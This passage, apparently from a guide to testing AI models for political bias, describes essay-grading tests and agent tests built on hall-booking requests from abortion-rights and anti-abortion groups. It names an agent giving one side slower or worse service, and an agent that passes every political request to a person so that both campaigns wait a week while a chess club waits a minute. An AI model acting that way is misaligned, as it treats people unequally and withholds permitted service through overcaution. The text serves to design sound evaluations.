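She can also ask for judgements in which the politics seems incidental. For example, she could have the model grade equally well-written student essays that take opposite sides on gun control. People from both parties should grade the essays first to check that they are equally well written. A model that has learned not to state opinions about guns may still favour one side when it gives marks.

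### Testing a model that acts

An agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, often can't just set out both sides. If it manages bookings for a community hall, it has to accept each request, reject it or pass it to a person. Declining to act can also favour a side, so the tester has to count what happens to each request as well as what the agent writes about it.

Suppose she writes 200 booking requests that differ in ordinary ways, such as the date and the number of guests. She randomly assigns half to a group that supports legal abortion and half to one that opposes it. If the agent accepts 81 requests from supporters and 68 from opponents, the gap is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. This is some evidence of a tilt, but she should repeat the test with more requests before relying on it. She should also compare how long each group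 waits, how many extra documents the agent demands and how often it makes mistakes, because an agent could accept both groups equally often and still give one worse service.

The same job can also test whether the agent kept the uncontested values. Some requests might involve blocking a fire exit, which the agent should refuse to do for anyone. A man who has threatened a speaker might ask for her home address. An agent that handles appointments for a clinic should notice that a patient has withdrawn her consent to an injection, even if the instruction to go ahead is still in the calendar. The tester shouldn't mention values in any of these tasks, because a model may recite a principle when asked about it but overlook it while doing something else.

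She also needs requests from a group with no connection to politics, such as a chess club. An agent that passes every request about abortion to a person treats both sides alike, so comparing them would show no bias. But if the chess club gets its room in a minute while both campaigns wait a week, the agent has learned to avoid the topic, which puts people on both sides at a disadvantage.
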